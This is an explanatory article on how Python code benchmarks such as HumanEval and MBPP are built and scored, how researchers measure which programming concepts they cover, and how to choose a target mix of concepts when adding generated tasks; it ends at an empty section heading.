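# Augmenting code benchmarks with generated tasks to cover missing programming concepts

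## How code benchmarks work and what a coverage gap is

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with an automatic way of marking the answers. Researchers give the problems to a language model, run the code it writes and report how much of it works. Two benchmarks from 2021, HumanEval and MBPP, became the standard tests for models that write Python. Both consist of short exercises, and both leave out large parts of the language. HumanEval includes a correct answer to each of its 164 problems, and none of those answers defines a class, opens a file or starts a thread. A model could therefore score 100% on HumanEval without being able to do any of these things. Ordinary software relies on all three, using classes to bundle data with the functions that act on it, files to keep data between runs, and threads to do several jobs at once.

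The zeros come from *Assessing and Improving the Representativeness of Code Generation Benchmarks Using Knowledge Units* (Ahasanuzzaman, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which counted the language features in the stored answers of both benchmarks. The features an answer uses can differ from those the problem requires. For classes, at least, human annotators agree with the count. Those recruited for *PythonSaga* (Yadav, Beniwal and Singh, 2024) found no problem in either benchmark that was mainly about object-oriented programming, the style built on classes.

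Coverage is how much of a benchmark exercises a given concept. A coverage gap is a concept within the benchmark's scope that its problems rarely or never exercise. One proposed remedy is to have a language model write problems on the missing concepts and add them to the existing ones. Whether that helps depends on what a problem contains and how it is scored.

### A task taken apart

A benchmark problem, or task, has a description that the model reads, a hidden reference solution, and tests that determine whether an answer passes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval and printed a few of its tasks. One asks for a function named `solution` that returns the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The description is a docstring, the explanatory text that Python programmers put at the top of a function, and it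 includes examples. In one example, the list is [5, 8, 7, 1] and the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, which puts 5 and 7 in positions 0 and 2. The model receives the function's opening line and the docstring and has to write the rest.

The reference solution is a working function body. It shows that the task is solvable and that the tests accept at least one correct answer, and researchers can inspect it to see which concepts the task involves. Benchmarks don't grade a model's answer by comparing it with this text, because a correct program can be written in many ways. Chen and colleagues tested BLEU, a score for textual overlap, and found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

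Each test calls the function on some input and compares the returned value with the expected one. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per task, and an answer has to pass all of them to be marked correct. Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues were studying, passed them all in about 17% of its attempts at the odd-numbers task. One successful attempt was a single line of code that looped through the positions and added up the qualifying entries.

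Tests of this sort check only what a function returns, not how it computes the result. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) reproduces an MBPP task to write a function that sorts a list "by using merge sort", a particular sorting method. The task's three tests only compare sorted lists, so a solution that called Python's built-in sorting function instead would pass all three. A task's description can therefore name a concept that the task doesn't measure.

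### From answers to a score

Language models answer with some randomness, so a single attempt at each task gives a noisy reading. The standard statistic is pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k sampled answers passes all the tests. The obvious way to get it is to draw k answers and look, but Chen and colleagues found that this varies too much from run to run. They drew a larger number n of answers for each task (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and computed

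pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers, picked at random from the n without putting any back, all turn out to be failures. The benchmark's score is the average of this quantity over all tasks.

Suppose a model gives 10 answers to a task and 3 pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.3. For pass@5, there are 21 ways to pick five answers from the seven failures and 252 ways to pick five from all ten, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@5 directly from the pass rate, as 1 − 0.7⁵ or 0.83, is biased and gives too low a result on average. Scores also depend heavily on k. In their paper, a model's reported success rate on HumanEval rose from 28.8% with one sample per task to 70.2% with a hundred. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on training code models,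 still uses the estimator.

Because a benchmark score is an average over tasks, it depends on which concepts those tasks cover. Every task counts equally, so one HumanEval task is worth 1/164 of the score, or about 0.6 percentage points. If the tasks are grouped by the main concept each involves, the score is the average of the pass rates on each concept, weighted by that concept's share of the tasks. A concept with no tasks has zero weight, so the model's pass rate on it could be anything from 0 to 100% without changing the score.

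### HumanEval and MBPP

OpenAI released HumanEval in July 2021 together with Codex. OpenAI staff wrote the tasks by hand because they had trained Codex on code from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, which already hosted solutions to many existing problem sets. More than ten public repositories, for instance, contained solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces. HumanEval's tasks test language comprehension, algorithms and simple mathematics, and Chen and colleagues compare some of them to easy software interview questions. Codex solved 28.8% on the first attempt. GPT-J, an open model of the time, solved 11.4%, and GPT-3 solved none.

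Google released MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) a month later. Its 974 tasks were written by crowd workers with basic knowledge of Python. For each task, a worker wrote a short problem statement, a function that solves it and three tests. The descriptions are usually one sentence long, and the median solution is five lines. Austin and colleagues tagged a random hundred tasks, some with more than one tag: 58 were mathematical, 43 involved processing lists, 19 involved processing strings and only 2 centred on any other data structure. Unlike HumanEval, MBPP includes its tests in the prompt, which shows the model what its answer has to satisfy. Google's largest model solved 59.6% of the tasks when given a few worked examples. That figure is not directly comparable with Codex's 28.8%, because Austin and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of 80 samples passed.

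The instructions to the crowd workers partly explain what MBPP lacks. The code had to be self-contained, could not print results to the console, and had to be checkable with three short assertions. Files, databases and network connections fit this format badly because they make a function's result depend on something outside the function. A class would fit, but few people would write one for a five-line exercise.

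Chen and colleagues said they were testing the generation of standalone functions from docstrings, and HumanEval doesn't need tasks with threads for that purpose. The missing tasks become a coverage gap when people take a HumanEval score as a measure of how well a model programs in Python. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues have this broader reading in mind when they compare the benchmarks with real software projects.

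Scores climbed quickly. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists pass@1 on HumanEval as 47.0% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002 and 69.5% for a fine-tuned version of Meta's Code Llama. By 2024, Yadav and colleagues described code benchmarks as close to saturation, meaning that models score so near the top that the benchmarks hardly distinguish them.

### What replaced them at the frontier

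Developers of the strongest models now advertise other results. A table of frontier scores that R&D World (2026) compiled in June from the developers' own documents omits HumanEval and MBPP. It lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Any such table is selective, so the omission is weak evidence by itself, but the companies' emphasis has also moved away from these two benchmarks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with large software migrations and the design of working electronic devices.

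SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from real repositories. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the model gets a problem report and the code as it was before the fix, and must change the code to solve the problem. Some hidden tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and are there to catch changes that break something else. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to select 500 of the tasks for SWE-bench Verified. Each task in ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, requires far more work. According to *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised version of the benchmark from the company Vetto, the model gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, and must write a new one that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small utilities to the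 SQLite database.

These benchmarks have not stayed in use for long. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Scores on Pro's public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, concludes that there should be "no leaderboard without an audit trail".

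Repository tasks probably narrow the particular gaps in HumanEval, since real Python projects are full of classes and file access, but they don't guarantee broad coverage. The original SWE-bench drew on 12 Python repositories, so its mix of concepts depends on what their maintainers happened to be fixing. Failures are also harder to interpret. A model that fails to repair a threading bug may be weak at threading, or it may have misread the bug report or edited the wrong file. Short tasks on a single concept take little compute and can in principle distinguish these causes, which is the best reason to still care about what HumanEval and MBPP leave out.

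### Ways of changing a benchmark

One way to repair a benchmark is to add tests to its existing tasks, as HumanEval+ does with HumanEval, to catch wrong answers that the old tests let through. If the old tests are kept, scores can only fall or stay the same. Adding tests does not change which concepts the benchmark covers.

They can also rewrite the tasks. Austin and colleagues did this to part of MBPP before releasing it. Some functions took a list and its length as separate arguments, some descriptions were too vague to follow (one asked for "the number of squares in a rectangle"), and some tests required behaviour that nobody would guess from the description. Editing and pruning by hand left 426 cleaner tasks. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, their model's success rate rose from 63% to 79%. The model and the underlying problems were the same, so rewriting tasks can by itself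 move a score by 16 points, which matters when explaining why a score moved after the tasks changed.

Neither repair gives any weight to a concept that had none. That requires new tasks, and Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues used a language model to write 440 of them on eleven concepts that the two benchmarks lack or barely cover. An augmented benchmark combines the original tasks with the new ones. Its score is an average over a different set of tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with earlier scores. For example, a model that solves 90% of HumanEval's 164 tasks and 50% of the new ones would score about 86% with 20 new tasks and about 75% with 100. The model is equally good in both cases, and the scores differ only because the designer added a different number of tasks.

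### Under-representation and irrelevant variance

Educational testers have names for these difficulties. They call the attribute that a test is supposed to measure its construct. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two major threats to reading a score as a measure of a construct. Construct under-representation means that a test is "too narrow and fails to include important dimensions or facets of the construct". Construct-irrelevant variance means that it is "too broad, containing excess reliable variance associated with other distinct constructs", or with the method of testing. Messick thought that every assessment has both problems to some degree.

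A benchmark meant to measure the ability to program in Python under-represents that ability if it has no tasks on classes, files or threads. Repeating the measurement does not fix this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time while systematically missing part of what it should cover.

Messick's other definition calls irrelevant variance "reliable", meaning that it recurs every time, unlike random noise, which averages out over many samples. It can raise or lower a score. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that requires so much reading that poor readers fail it. OpenAI describes a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, where one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another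 name fails. Irrelevant easiness arises when some test-takers already know the material, as when a musician knows the piece set for sight-reading or a model was trained on a task's solution.

Augmentation is meant to reduce under-representation, but each added task can introduce irrelevant variance. A model may fail a generated task on threads because it can't write threaded code. It may also fail because the description is longer and harder to follow than any in HumanEval, or because the tests require a detail that the description omits. A model may pass because a closely related model wrote the task in a style that is easy for it. In the score, all of these would look like skill with threads or the lack of it.

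Which influences count as irrelevant is partly a matter of choice. Messick called the question "tricky and contentious" and gave the example of skill in communicating mathematics, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant if the test is also meant to measure communication. Similarly, having to work through a long, untidy specification distorts a measurement of whether a model knows Python's threading tools, but it belongs in a test of whether the model can do a programmer's work.

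## Defining programming concepts and measuring which ones a benchmark covers

To show that a benchmark lacks a concept, researchers need a list of concepts and a rule for deciding when a task exercises one. Neither is obvious, since HumanEval's odd-numbers task, described above, could be about arithmetic, lists, loops, conditions or all four. Researchers have classified tasks by human judgement, by the language features in their solutions, by subject area and by patterns inside a language model, and the results differ, sometimes by a lot.

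### One label per task, chosen by people

Yadav and colleagues compiled a list of 38 concepts from the popular coding sites GeeksForGeeks, LeetCode and HackerEarth. They classed 11 as basic (such as variables and file handling), 12 as intermediate (such as sorting and recursion) and 15 as advanced (such as graphs and concurrency). Five postgraduate students, each with at least three years of experience in Python and competitive programming, then labelled all 164 HumanEval tasks and a random 164 from MBPP, about a sixth of that benchmark. The students had no internet access and no time limit.

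Five students each labeled every task with the one concept they thought most crucial to solving it, and the team averaged their labels. For example, if three students label a task as mathematics and two as control flow, the task adds 0.6 to the mathematics total and 0.4 to the control flow total.

Five concepts took 72.1% of HumanEval and 77.3% of the MBPP sample: mathematics, control flow and conditions, basic data structures, variables and data types, and built-in functions. All the advanced concepts together took 1.09% and 3.04%, or about two tasks and five. Fourteen concepts had no tasks at all, including object-oriented programming, linked lists, trees, graphs and backtracking. (The paper gives this as 37.8% of the list, which is 14 out of 37. The number of concepts may really be 37, since the team's own benchmark has 185 tasks at five per concept.)

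An advantage of this method is that people judge the task itself rather than one particular answer to it. But "absent" only means that nobody chose the concept as a task's main one. For example, every HumanEval task asks for a function, yet "function", which is on the list, isn't among the five most common labels. Similarly, a task that involves catching an error could be labeled as string manipulation.

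*CodeEval* (2026) builds each problem around a concept chosen beforehand, such as recursion or asynchronous programming, so there is no need to guess the main concept afterwards. The label therefore records the concept the task's writer intended to test, which may not be the one the task actually tests.

### Counting language features in reference solutions

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues use a different unit, the knowledge unit (KU), which they define as "a cohesive set of key capabilities" that the building blocks of a programming language offer. These building blocks include constructs, which are parts of the language's grammar such as `try` and `except` for catching errors, and APIs, which are ready-made functions and classes such as those in Python's `threading` module. A capability is something a programmer can do with these building blocks. For instance, the concurrency KU has four capabilities: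 running threads, running separate processes, writing asynchronous code with `async` and `await`, and scheduling work through the `concurrent.futures` module. The word "key" is meant to exclude overly specific capabilities, but the definition doesn't set a cutoff.

In earlier work on Java, the researchers took their KUs from Oracle's certification exams. For Python, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to list the KUs and their capabilities, using a prompt that explained the idea and gave loops as an example. They then asked for more KUs up to five times, by which point its answers contained nothing new. Two members of the team reviewed the output and removed KUs tied to outside libraries, such as the data analysis library pandas, which left 20 KUs.

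To check the list, the team compared it with the topics of the Python Institute's four levels of certification exam and concluded that it covered their core and advanced concepts. The list also included some concepts that the exams don't explicitly name: generators (functions that produce values one at a time), closures (functions that remember variables from the function that created them) and decorators (wrappers that change how a function behaves).

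GPT-4o-mini also does the counting. Its prompt contains the 20 KUs with their capabilities, two worked examples and the code to analyse, and it returns the number of instances of each KU. Suppose the code creates one thread, defines two asynchronous functions and runs one task through `concurrent.futures`. The count for concurrency is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues ran this detector on the reference solution of every task, so each task received a list of 20 numbers. They then computed

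coverage of K = (instances of K in the benchmark ÷ instances of all KUs in the benchmark) × 100%

The detector found the same ten KUs in both benchmarks, with these shares of all instances:

| Knowledge unit | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 40.21 | 36.89 |
| Variables | 26.30 | 26.35 |
| Conditions | 13.57 | 7.73 |
| Loops | 8.13 | 6.39 |
| Data structures | 4.55 | 2.83 |
| Functions | 4.02 | 18.14 |
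| String manipulation | 2.35 | 0.84 |
| Comprehensions | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Anonymous functions | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Exception handling | 0.10 | 0.02 |

It found none of the other ten concepts in either benchmark. The ten are object-oriented programming, file handling, concurrency, networking, databases, serialization (converting data to a format such as JSON for storage or transmission), context managers (Python's `with` statement), generators, closures and decorators.

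Some of the differences in the table probably come from how the benchmarks store their data. Functions account for 4% of instances in HumanEval and 18% in MBPP, although the tasks in both require writing functions. HumanEval's reference solutions contain only function bodies, while MBPP's also include the `def` line.

Some code also counts more than once under the capability list. Read literally, the list gives three instances for the line `total = 0`: assigning a variable and using a numeric type, which both belong to the variables KU, and using an assignment operator, which belongs to the operators KU. Operators and variables make up two-thirds of all instances in HumanEval, and part of that share must come from how finely the list divides basic syntax.

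To validate the detector, two of the researchers labelled the HumanEval solutions and 200 files from real projects by hand. They report an accuracy of 93%. Overall accuracy isn't very informative about rare concepts, and coverage gaps involve rare concepts. If 10 out of 1,000 solutions use a generator, a detector that always answers "no generator" is right 99% of the time but misses all 10. To trust a count of zero, a reader would want to know how often the detector misses each KU, which the study doesn't report.

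Some KUs can be checked exactly. Python's built-in parser, `ast`, breaks code into labelled parts, and class definitions, `yield` and `with` each have their own label. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues preferred a language model because tools that analyse code without running it are costly to develop and often miss context. That is a reasonable argument for closures, or for deciding whether a call to `read()` refers to a file. Checking whether a solution defines a class is much simpler, and a parser would do it for all 1,138 tasks.

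### Libraries and subject areas

Code can also be classified by its purpose. BigCodeBench, a 2024 benchmark by Zhuo and colleagues, has 1,140 Python tasks that involve using several tools together. In *DOMAINEVAL*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) followed BigCodeBench in choosing six domains: computation, networking, basic operations, system, visualization and cryptography. They collected GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars and assigned each to a domain using its topic labels and README file. They then turned functions that already had tests into tasks and gave each function the domain of its repository.

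This takes little work, but the labels are crude. The visualization group includes a function called `hsl_to_rgb`, which converts a colour from one numerical notation to another but doesn't draw anything. The networking group includes `format_html`, from the web framework Django. Another networking task checks whether text is a valid internet address. Its solution passes the text to a library and returns `False` if the library raises an error. By the KU capabilities, this task covers exception handling and probably not networking, because the code never sends or receives anything.

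The domains also differ in size. Of DomainEval's 2,454 tasks, 1,705 are in computation, while system and cryptography have 100 each. Zhu and colleagues tested 12 models and weighted the six domains equally, which gave a mean pass@1 of 53.4%. Weighting every task equally, as HumanEval does, would have raised the mean to about 72.7%, because the models did best on computation, the largest domain.

Two benchmarks can also use the same domain name for different skills. BigCodeBench found that models were good at cryptography, but in DomainEval it was their worst domain, with an average pass@1 of 33.08% compared with 82.44% for computation. Zhu and colleagues consider these results compatible because BigCodeBench asks models to call existing cryptographic functions, while DomainEval asks them to write such functions. A benchmark can therefore have many tasks labeled "cryptography" and still not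 test one of these skills.

One reported failure suggests that even this distinction is too coarse. GPT-4o-mini had to recover the two prime numbers behind a key for RSA, a widely used encryption method. Its code took the square root of a very large integer with `**0.5`, which converts the integer to a floating-point number, and crashed because the integer was too big to convert. The correct solution uses `math.isqrt`, which works on integers of any size. The mistake was about how Python handles numbers, and it could have occurred in a task unrelated to encryption.

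### Features inside a model

The fourth approach takes its concepts from a language model's internal representations. The model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at every layer. Each number helps to represent many ideas, so the numbers are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild these lists from a large dictionary of features, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive at any one time. The aim is for each feature to correspond to one recognisable idea. Another language model then gives each feature a short label, such as "Code testing", based on the passages that activate it most strongly.

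Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use such a dictionary as the list of concepts. The dictionary for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,500 features, and the one for Google's Gemma 2 2B has about 16,400. For each task i, they add up the activation of feature c over all the tokens in the task's text and divide by the number of tokens, so that long tasks don't dominate. Call the result s(c, i). The coverage of c in a benchmark with K features in the dictionary is

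coverage of c = Σᵢ s(c, i) ÷ [(1/K) Σ_c′ Σᵢ s(c′, i)]

A feature's coverage is its total divided by the average total over all features. If a dictionary had only three features, with totals of 6, 3 and 0, the average would be 3 and the coverages would be 2, 1 and 0. A coverage of 1 means the feature's total is average for that benchmark.

A feature counts as missing from a suite of several benchmarks if its average coverage across the suite is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. The lowest tenth of the remaining features count as underrepresented. Because this second category is relative, even a sensible suite would have a tenth of its remaining features in it.

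Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, using features from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. In SWE-bench, "coding errors" and "bug" had the highest coverage. "Web development code", "Data plots and analysis" and "Code testing" were also well represented, which makes sense because the benchmark includes the repositories of Django, the plotting library matplotlib and the testing tool pytest. "Compilation" and "computer security" were among the least covered, and none of SWE-bench's 12 repositories is a compiler or a security project. For Terminal-Bench, they report the overall distribution of scores but don't name any concepts. They didn't analyse HumanEval or MBPP, so their results can't be used to check the finding of ten missing KUs.

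The SWE-bench findings are plausible, but they concern the text the model reads rather than the knowledge a solution requires. Every SWE-bench task includes a problem report, so "bug" would score highly whatever the repairs involved. Conversely, a description can omit a concept that nearly every solution uses, as when it asks for a sum without mentioning loops. The method could also be run on reference solutions. Bohacek and colleagues did something similar with a chat benchmark by including the models' answers in the text.

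Deciding which missing features matter also takes judgement. The Llama dictionary, for example, has a feature for discussions of Premier League football, which no coding benchmark needs to cover. Bohacek and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to classify which features were relevant to each benchmark. It classified 29.4% of the Llama features and 32.0% of the Gemma features as relevant to SWE-bench, and 20.7% and 22.8% as relevant to Terminal-Bench. Some features that do concern code have labels too vague to act on. One of the least covered in SWE-bench is "Random characters and code", and it's hard to see what task would cover it.

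The number of missing features can't be compared between models, because the Llama and Gemma dictionaries led to similar themes but divide them differently. For example, one Llama feature is about explaining how long something takes, and its closest Gemma match is a broader feature for dates and numeric sequences. Repeating the analysis 100 times, each time with a random fifth of the examples removed, changed the scores very little, so the method is fairly stable once the dictionary is fixed.

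The most serious limitation, which Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge, is that the analysis can't detect a concept the model doesn't represent. If a model has learned nothing about some part of Python, its dictionary will have no feature for it, so the analysis won't flag it as missing from the benchmark. Testing the model on such concepts would be the most revealing.

### One task, two solutions

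Here are two ways to write the body of the function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions:

```python
# first version
return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)

# second version
total = 0
for x in lst[::2]:
    if x % 2 == 1:
        total += x
return total
```

Both solutions are correct. The first contains a generator expression, which the KU list puts under comprehensions, and has no separate loop statement. The second has a loop, a condition and a variable, but no comprehension. If HumanEval's maintainers rewrote all their reference solutions in the other style, the benchmark's KU coverage would change even though the tasks stayed the same. Human annotators who read only the description would have no reason to change their labels.

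Giving each task a single label can hide the other concepts it uses. If ten tasks each read a log file, skip any line that causes an error and count the remaining entries for each user, someone who has to choose one label will probably choose file handling. The benchmark then appears to have no tasks on exceptions, even though all ten involve them. Multiple labels describe the code more accurately, but they make the benchmark look more varied than it is, because the same ten tasks count towards files, exceptions, loops, strings and dictionaries. A model that fails all ten tasks may be weak at only one of these five concepts.

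When a task can have several labels, researchers must also decide how much use of a concept is enough for its label to apply. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues treat a KU as covered if the code uses any one of its capabilities. They list eight capabilities for object-oriented programming, from defining a class to inheritance and polymorphism (letting different classes respond to the same call in their own way). A task that only defines a trivial class would therefore count as covering the KU, just like one that depends on all eight.

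### Counting occurrences or counting tasks

The KU formula counts occurrences, while a benchmark score counts tasks, so a concept's share of occurrences can differ greatly from the share of tasks that require it. For example, a benchmark might have 100 tasks whose solutions each contain 19 instances of ordinary syntax. If every solution also starts one thread, concurrency accounts for 100 of 2,000 instances, or 5%. The share is also 5% if one solution starts 100 threads and the others start none. A model that can't write threaded code would score 0% in the first case and could score 99% in the second.

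The share of tasks that involve a concept is therefore the better measure for interpreting a score. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues could calculate it from the 20 counts they stored for each task. They do report how unevenly each KU is spread across tasks, using the Gini index, a measure of inequality. The index is 0 if every task has the same number of instances and approaches 1 if a few tasks have nearly all of them. It is above 0.85 for string manipulation and exception handling in both benchmarks. It would be 0.85 if 15% of the tasks shared the instances equally and the other 85% had none.

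Occurrence shares are also hard to interpret because they always add up to 100%. Adding tasks full of loops lowers the share of string manipulation even if every string task remains. A concept's share can therefore fall because the benchmark has lost occurrences of it or only because it has gained occurrences of other concepts.

### Drawing up the list

The proportion of concepts that a benchmark lacks depends heavily on where the list draws its boundaries. The KU data for HumanEval can give any of these answers:

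| List and rule | Missing from HumanEval |
|---|---|
| The 20 KUs, where any instance counts | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| The 20 KUs, where a KU needs at least 1% of instances | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Files, databases, networking and serialization merged into one KU | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Operators, variables, conditions and loops merged into one KU | 10 of 17 (59%) |

None of these groupings is unreasonable. The list behind PythonSaga combines closures and decorators, which are separate KUs, but has separate entries for ordinary and advanced object-oriented programming. Weighting the concepts by how often they occur also changes the result. In the real projects that Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues used for comparison, the ten missing KUs make up only about 13% of instances.

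A benchmark's measured coverage depends on how finely the concepts are divided. *UniCode* (2025) divides algorithmic knowledge into 9 tags, 31 subtags and 161 skills. A benchmark with one single-skill task for each tag would cover all nine tags but fewer than 6% of the skills. The list of skills is more useful for writing the missing tasks, but each skill then has very few tasks, so results for individual skills become unreliable.

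A list's omissions matter even more than its groupings, because an omitted concept can never show up as a gap. The coding sites behind PythonSaga's list set a lot of algorithm puzzles, and the list includes trees, graphs and backtracking but not databases, networking or generators. The KU list includes those last three but not the first three. So the 14 concepts missing under one scheme are mostly different from the ten missing under the other, although object-oriented programming is missing under both.

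GPT-4o-mini's role in writing the KU list is a particular concern because the model might overlook the same things as the people who wrote the benchmarks. Language models learn Python largely from the public code and tutorials that also shape people's idea of a normal exercise. GPT-4o-mini clearly didn't overlook everything, since half of its list is missing from HumanEval, but the list includes no capabilities for recursion, type annotations, dates and times, or running other programs. One of DomainEval's system tasks runs the Linux command `free` and extracts the amount of available memory from the output. The KU detector would register the string handling, the loop and the error that the function raises if it finds no memory figures, but it has no category for running the command, which is the point of the task.

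The team was inconsistent in its human review, removing pandas because it is an outside library but keeping requests and SQLAlchemy, which are also outside libraries, as examples under networking and databases. The comparison with certification exams is a useful safeguard because the exams don't depend on GPT-4o-mini, but it can only catch missing concepts that the exams test. Comparing several lists from unrelated sources would catch more, including recursion, which is on PythonSaga's list.

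A concept that never occurs in a benchmark scores zero whether one counts occurrences or tasks. The absence of the ten missing KUs is therefore a firmer finding than any of the percentages, provided that the detector didn't miss anything. Low shares are harder to interpret. In HumanEval, comprehensions account for 0.39% of instances and exception handling for 0.10%, and Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues wrote new tasks for exception handling but not for comprehensions. Justifying that difference requires a view of how often each concept ought to appear, which neither the list nor the counting rule provides.

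## Choosing the mix of concepts a benchmark should match

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues compared the benchmarks with real Python projects, where comprehensions account for 0.22% of KU instances and exception handling for 4.02%. They therefore treated exception handling as a gap, but not comprehensions. By that standard, HumanEval has more comprehensions than it needs and only about a fortieth of the exception handling it needs.

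The real projects serve here as a target distribution, the mix of concepts that designers want a benchmark to match. A different target gives a different list of gaps. If the target were an equal 5% for each of the 20 KUs, HumanEval would also have too little coverage of functions, data structures and string manipulation. The real projects would miss that target too, since 14 of the 20 KUs fall below 5% in them. Designers can also base the target on records of what people ask models to do.

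### Equal numbers for every concept

Yadav and colleagues included five tasks per concept in PythonSaga. An equal split requires no data about how people program, and each concept's pass rate is based on the same number of tasks.

*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) made a similar choice, even though its mostly Microsoft team had records of more than a billion code suggestions that programmers had accepted, rejected or edited. The team used these records to choose task categories, including a category only if it accounted for at least 5% of the poorly received suggestions in at least four of six programming languages. But they then gave each of the six resulting categories 50 tasks per language, and called the benchmark "balanced rather than proportional".

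Their reason was statistical power. If a model solves half the tasks in a group of 50, its pass rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Concurrency has a 0.41% share in real code, so a benchmark of the same size (1,800 tasks) that matched this share would have only seven concurrency tasks, and the standard error would be about 19 points. That much noise would hide most differences between models.

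Giving every concept the same number of tasks makes the mix depend on how someone happened to divide up the list of concepts. PythonSaga's list has one entry for linked lists and another for circular and doubly linked lists, so linked lists of all kinds get ten tasks while error handling gets five. It's hard to think of a programming job where that ratio would be right.

### Shares found in real code

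Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues took their target from RepoReapers, a hand-checked list of properly engineered GitHub projects. Of the 46 projects written mainly in Python, 15 were organizational and 31 were utility projects. The team took all 15 organizational projects and a random 15 of the utility projects, downloaded them in November 2024, and ran their KU detector on 7,573 files. They kept the test files because removing them hadn't changed the proportions in an initial analysis. The target for each KU is its median share across the 30 projects.

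Their argument for using real projects as the reference draws on distributive fairness, the idea that outcomes should be appropriate but need not be equal. Real projects don't use all concepts equally, but their mix reflects what developers needed to get software working. On this view, a benchmark closer to that mix gives a more reliable picture of how a model will do on real programming, while one that omits concepts can hide a model's weaknesses in them. This is a sensible starting point because the target comes from outside the benchmark and doesn't depend on personal opinion about whether closures matter more than files.

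The target still depends on which projects are used to calculate it. File handling has a median share of 0.73% in the organizational projects and 1.41% in the utility projects. For databases, the medians are 0.34% and 0.73%. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups for any KU, but with 15 projects in each group and a strict threshold (p below 0.0025, to allow for 20 comparisons), the test could easily miss a twofold difference. Medians also hide concepts that are important to only a minority of projects. If databases made up a tenth of the instances in 14 of the 30 projects and none in the other 16, the median would be zero.

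The mix also depends on what researchers count. *Exploring Code Style Transfer with Neural Networks* (2022) describes a 2021 study by Yun Peng that covered 35 popular Python projects and 4.3 million lines of code. Decorators were among the five most used of that study's 22 language features, but they rank twelfth of 20 in the KU count, at 0.75%. The two lists of features differ, so the studies don't contradict each other, but a designer who followed Peng's ranking would want many more decorator tasks.

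### Shares of what users ask for

Existing code shows what programmers have written over many years, but people who read benchmark scores usually want to know how a model will handle the work they are about to give it. Several recent datasets record this kind of work.

Taking tasks from real repositories doesn't guarantee a realistic mix of work. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) sampled about 20,000 sessions from coding-agent traffic in June and July 2026 and identified 14,603 as being about code. Of the 7,590 to which it could assign a task type, 13.8% were bug fixes, compared with 67.4% of a pool of 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench.

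Usage can change quickly, though. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. Over the whole period, 26% of sessions were for fixing code and 25% for writing it. But the monthly share for fixing code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share for running and deploying software rose from 14% to 21%. A benchmark matched to the October sessions would have about 1.7 times as much debugging as one matched to the April sessions. Code in established projects probably changes more slowly, which is a reason to use it as the reference.

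The results also depend on whose requests the researchers collect. In *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025), web design was the most common topic, at 9.6% of conversations, followed by training machine-learning models and deploying AI bots, at 8.7%. Game development was one of the main topics on the platform behind *BigCodeArena* (2025), which probably reflects people trying out models more than paid programming. *SWE-chat* (2026) has almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs, and warns that these early adopters may not be typical. *REAP* (2026) draws on a single company's code, and no type of task makes up more than a quarter of its benchmark.

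Requests logged as coming from users need checking, because people didn't write all of them. *RealSWE* (2026) took 1,589 opening requests from the SWE-chat logs and discarded 871, including 542 that a language model had written and 273 that software tools had inserted.

These datasets are hard to use for filling concept gaps mainly because they classify requests by activity or subject. None of them includes counts of generators or context managers, and a request to fix a bug could involve any KU. Researchers could instead run a KU detector on the code that agents wrote in response, since the SWE-chat logs include file edits. The result would still be biased towards work that people already trust models to do. If models are bad at threading and users know it, users may do that work themselves, and a benchmark matched to their requests would have few threading tasks.

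### Measuring the mismatch

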